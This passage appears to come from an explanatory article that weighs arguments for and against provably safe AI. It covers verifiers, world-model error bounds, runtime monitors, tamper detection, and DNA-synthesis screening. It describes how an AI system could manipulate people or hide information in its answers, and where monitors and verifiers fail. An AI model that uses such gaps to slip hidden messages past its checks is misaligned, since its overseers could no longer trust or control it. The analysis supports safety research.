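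The water tank has such a model. The verifier uses the worst case within known limits, so nobody has to predict how much water customers will draw or know the exact level in the tank. Dickson's objection about initial conditions therefore fails for systems like the tank, where the measurement error has a reliable limit. It is still a good objection for chaotic systems, where a tiny initial error soon grows until the limits allow almost anything. Ammann agrees that her approach suits such systems badly.

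She applies the same idea to viruses, arguing that a verifier wouldn't need to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. It could instead check that no protein the virus codes for reacts with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that would let the virus in. Each check would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres.

This calculation is far smaller than Dickson's, but it answers a narrower question. A DNA sequence could also code for a poison, or for a virus that destroys crops. The verifier would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it would need a reliable limit on the error of each simulated reaction. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

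One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that merely refuse to make *certain* pathogens. A proof of that is much more realistic, because the machine compares the letters of an ordered sequence with those of sequences on a list, and the specification doesn't have to define illness. But the theorem would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and a customer might order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them.

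Most environments include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them by a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. This can work for a warehouse robot. If its model allows for workers walking in any direction at up to a given speed, the robot can keep far enough away from all of them. The approach is much less promising against manipulation. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model broad enough to be sound might have to allow that a person could do anything after reading a message, and the verifier would then have to block every message.

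A verifier can get around this when a problem has exactly one correct answer, by requiring a proof that the answer is correct and unique. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit of hidden information. Few requests to a chatbot have a unique answer, and Ammann doesn't consider her approach promising for chatbots.

### When the world model is wrong

Dickson also accuses the defenders of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. He is right about the 2024 paper, which explicitly includes probabilistic limits. But Dickson's criticism applies to Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe machines for which a violation is "provably physically impossible".

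A probabilistic guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the tank, with one step a minute and an ε of one in a million:

```
one day    (1,440 steps):      0.999999^1,440     ≈  99.9%
one year   (525,600 steps):    0.999999^525,600   ≈  59%
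```

The guarantee is strong for a day but weak for a year, which is one reason Ammann recommends verifying a system for short periods and renewing the approval. Finding ε is difficult. Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve sticks, but they have no such records for events that have never happened. An attacker can also cause the rare event deliberately.

The defenders' other safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. Suppose a valve jams and customers draw nothing, which the tank's model doesn't allow. The level rises faster than it should, and the monitor detects this at the next reading, even with errors in the gauge. If the tank is half full, the monitor can stop the pump well before the tank overflows, but if the gauge read 960 and the verifier approved 48 litres, the tank may already have overflowed.

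Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, contrary to what a commenter under the same post argued, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. But monitoring works only if sensors can detect the error and there is still time to return to a safe state. The emergency brake in the car example met both conditions, but the release of a virus would fail the second, because no backup controller can recall the virus.

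Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show which program a chip is running, but someone could still cover a sensor or swap the chemicals in a synthesiser. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list provably valid sensors and tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

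### Systems built to match their models

Engineers design a processor to behave like its description, and manufacturers discard chips that fail the tests. Software proofs can therefore start with a nearly complete model of the processor, although Spectre showed that even that model can omit something important. Nobody designed the human body or a city street to match a description, so modellers have to discover the rules and can't know when they have found them all.

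The defenders have the better case for software and for physical systems with few variables, known limits and a safe way to stop. Ammann's examples of suitable uses include electrical grids and supply chains. Many parts of these are engineered, though each still needs limits loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. Dickson has the better case for new pathogens, misinformation and an AI system at large in the world, because nobody has shown how to find such limits for these.

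Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general argument against this pessimism. They say that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their effects, so if AI is capable enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model good enough for an attack may not be good enough for a guarantee. An attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier approves. The attacker's model can also be a neural network that nobody understands.

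Proofs about software can still reduce physical danger, because many attacks on physical systems start with a computer. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading candidate for a demonstration, could help keep attackers out of the controls of a power station or water system. It would not stop an authorised AI system from running the power station badly.
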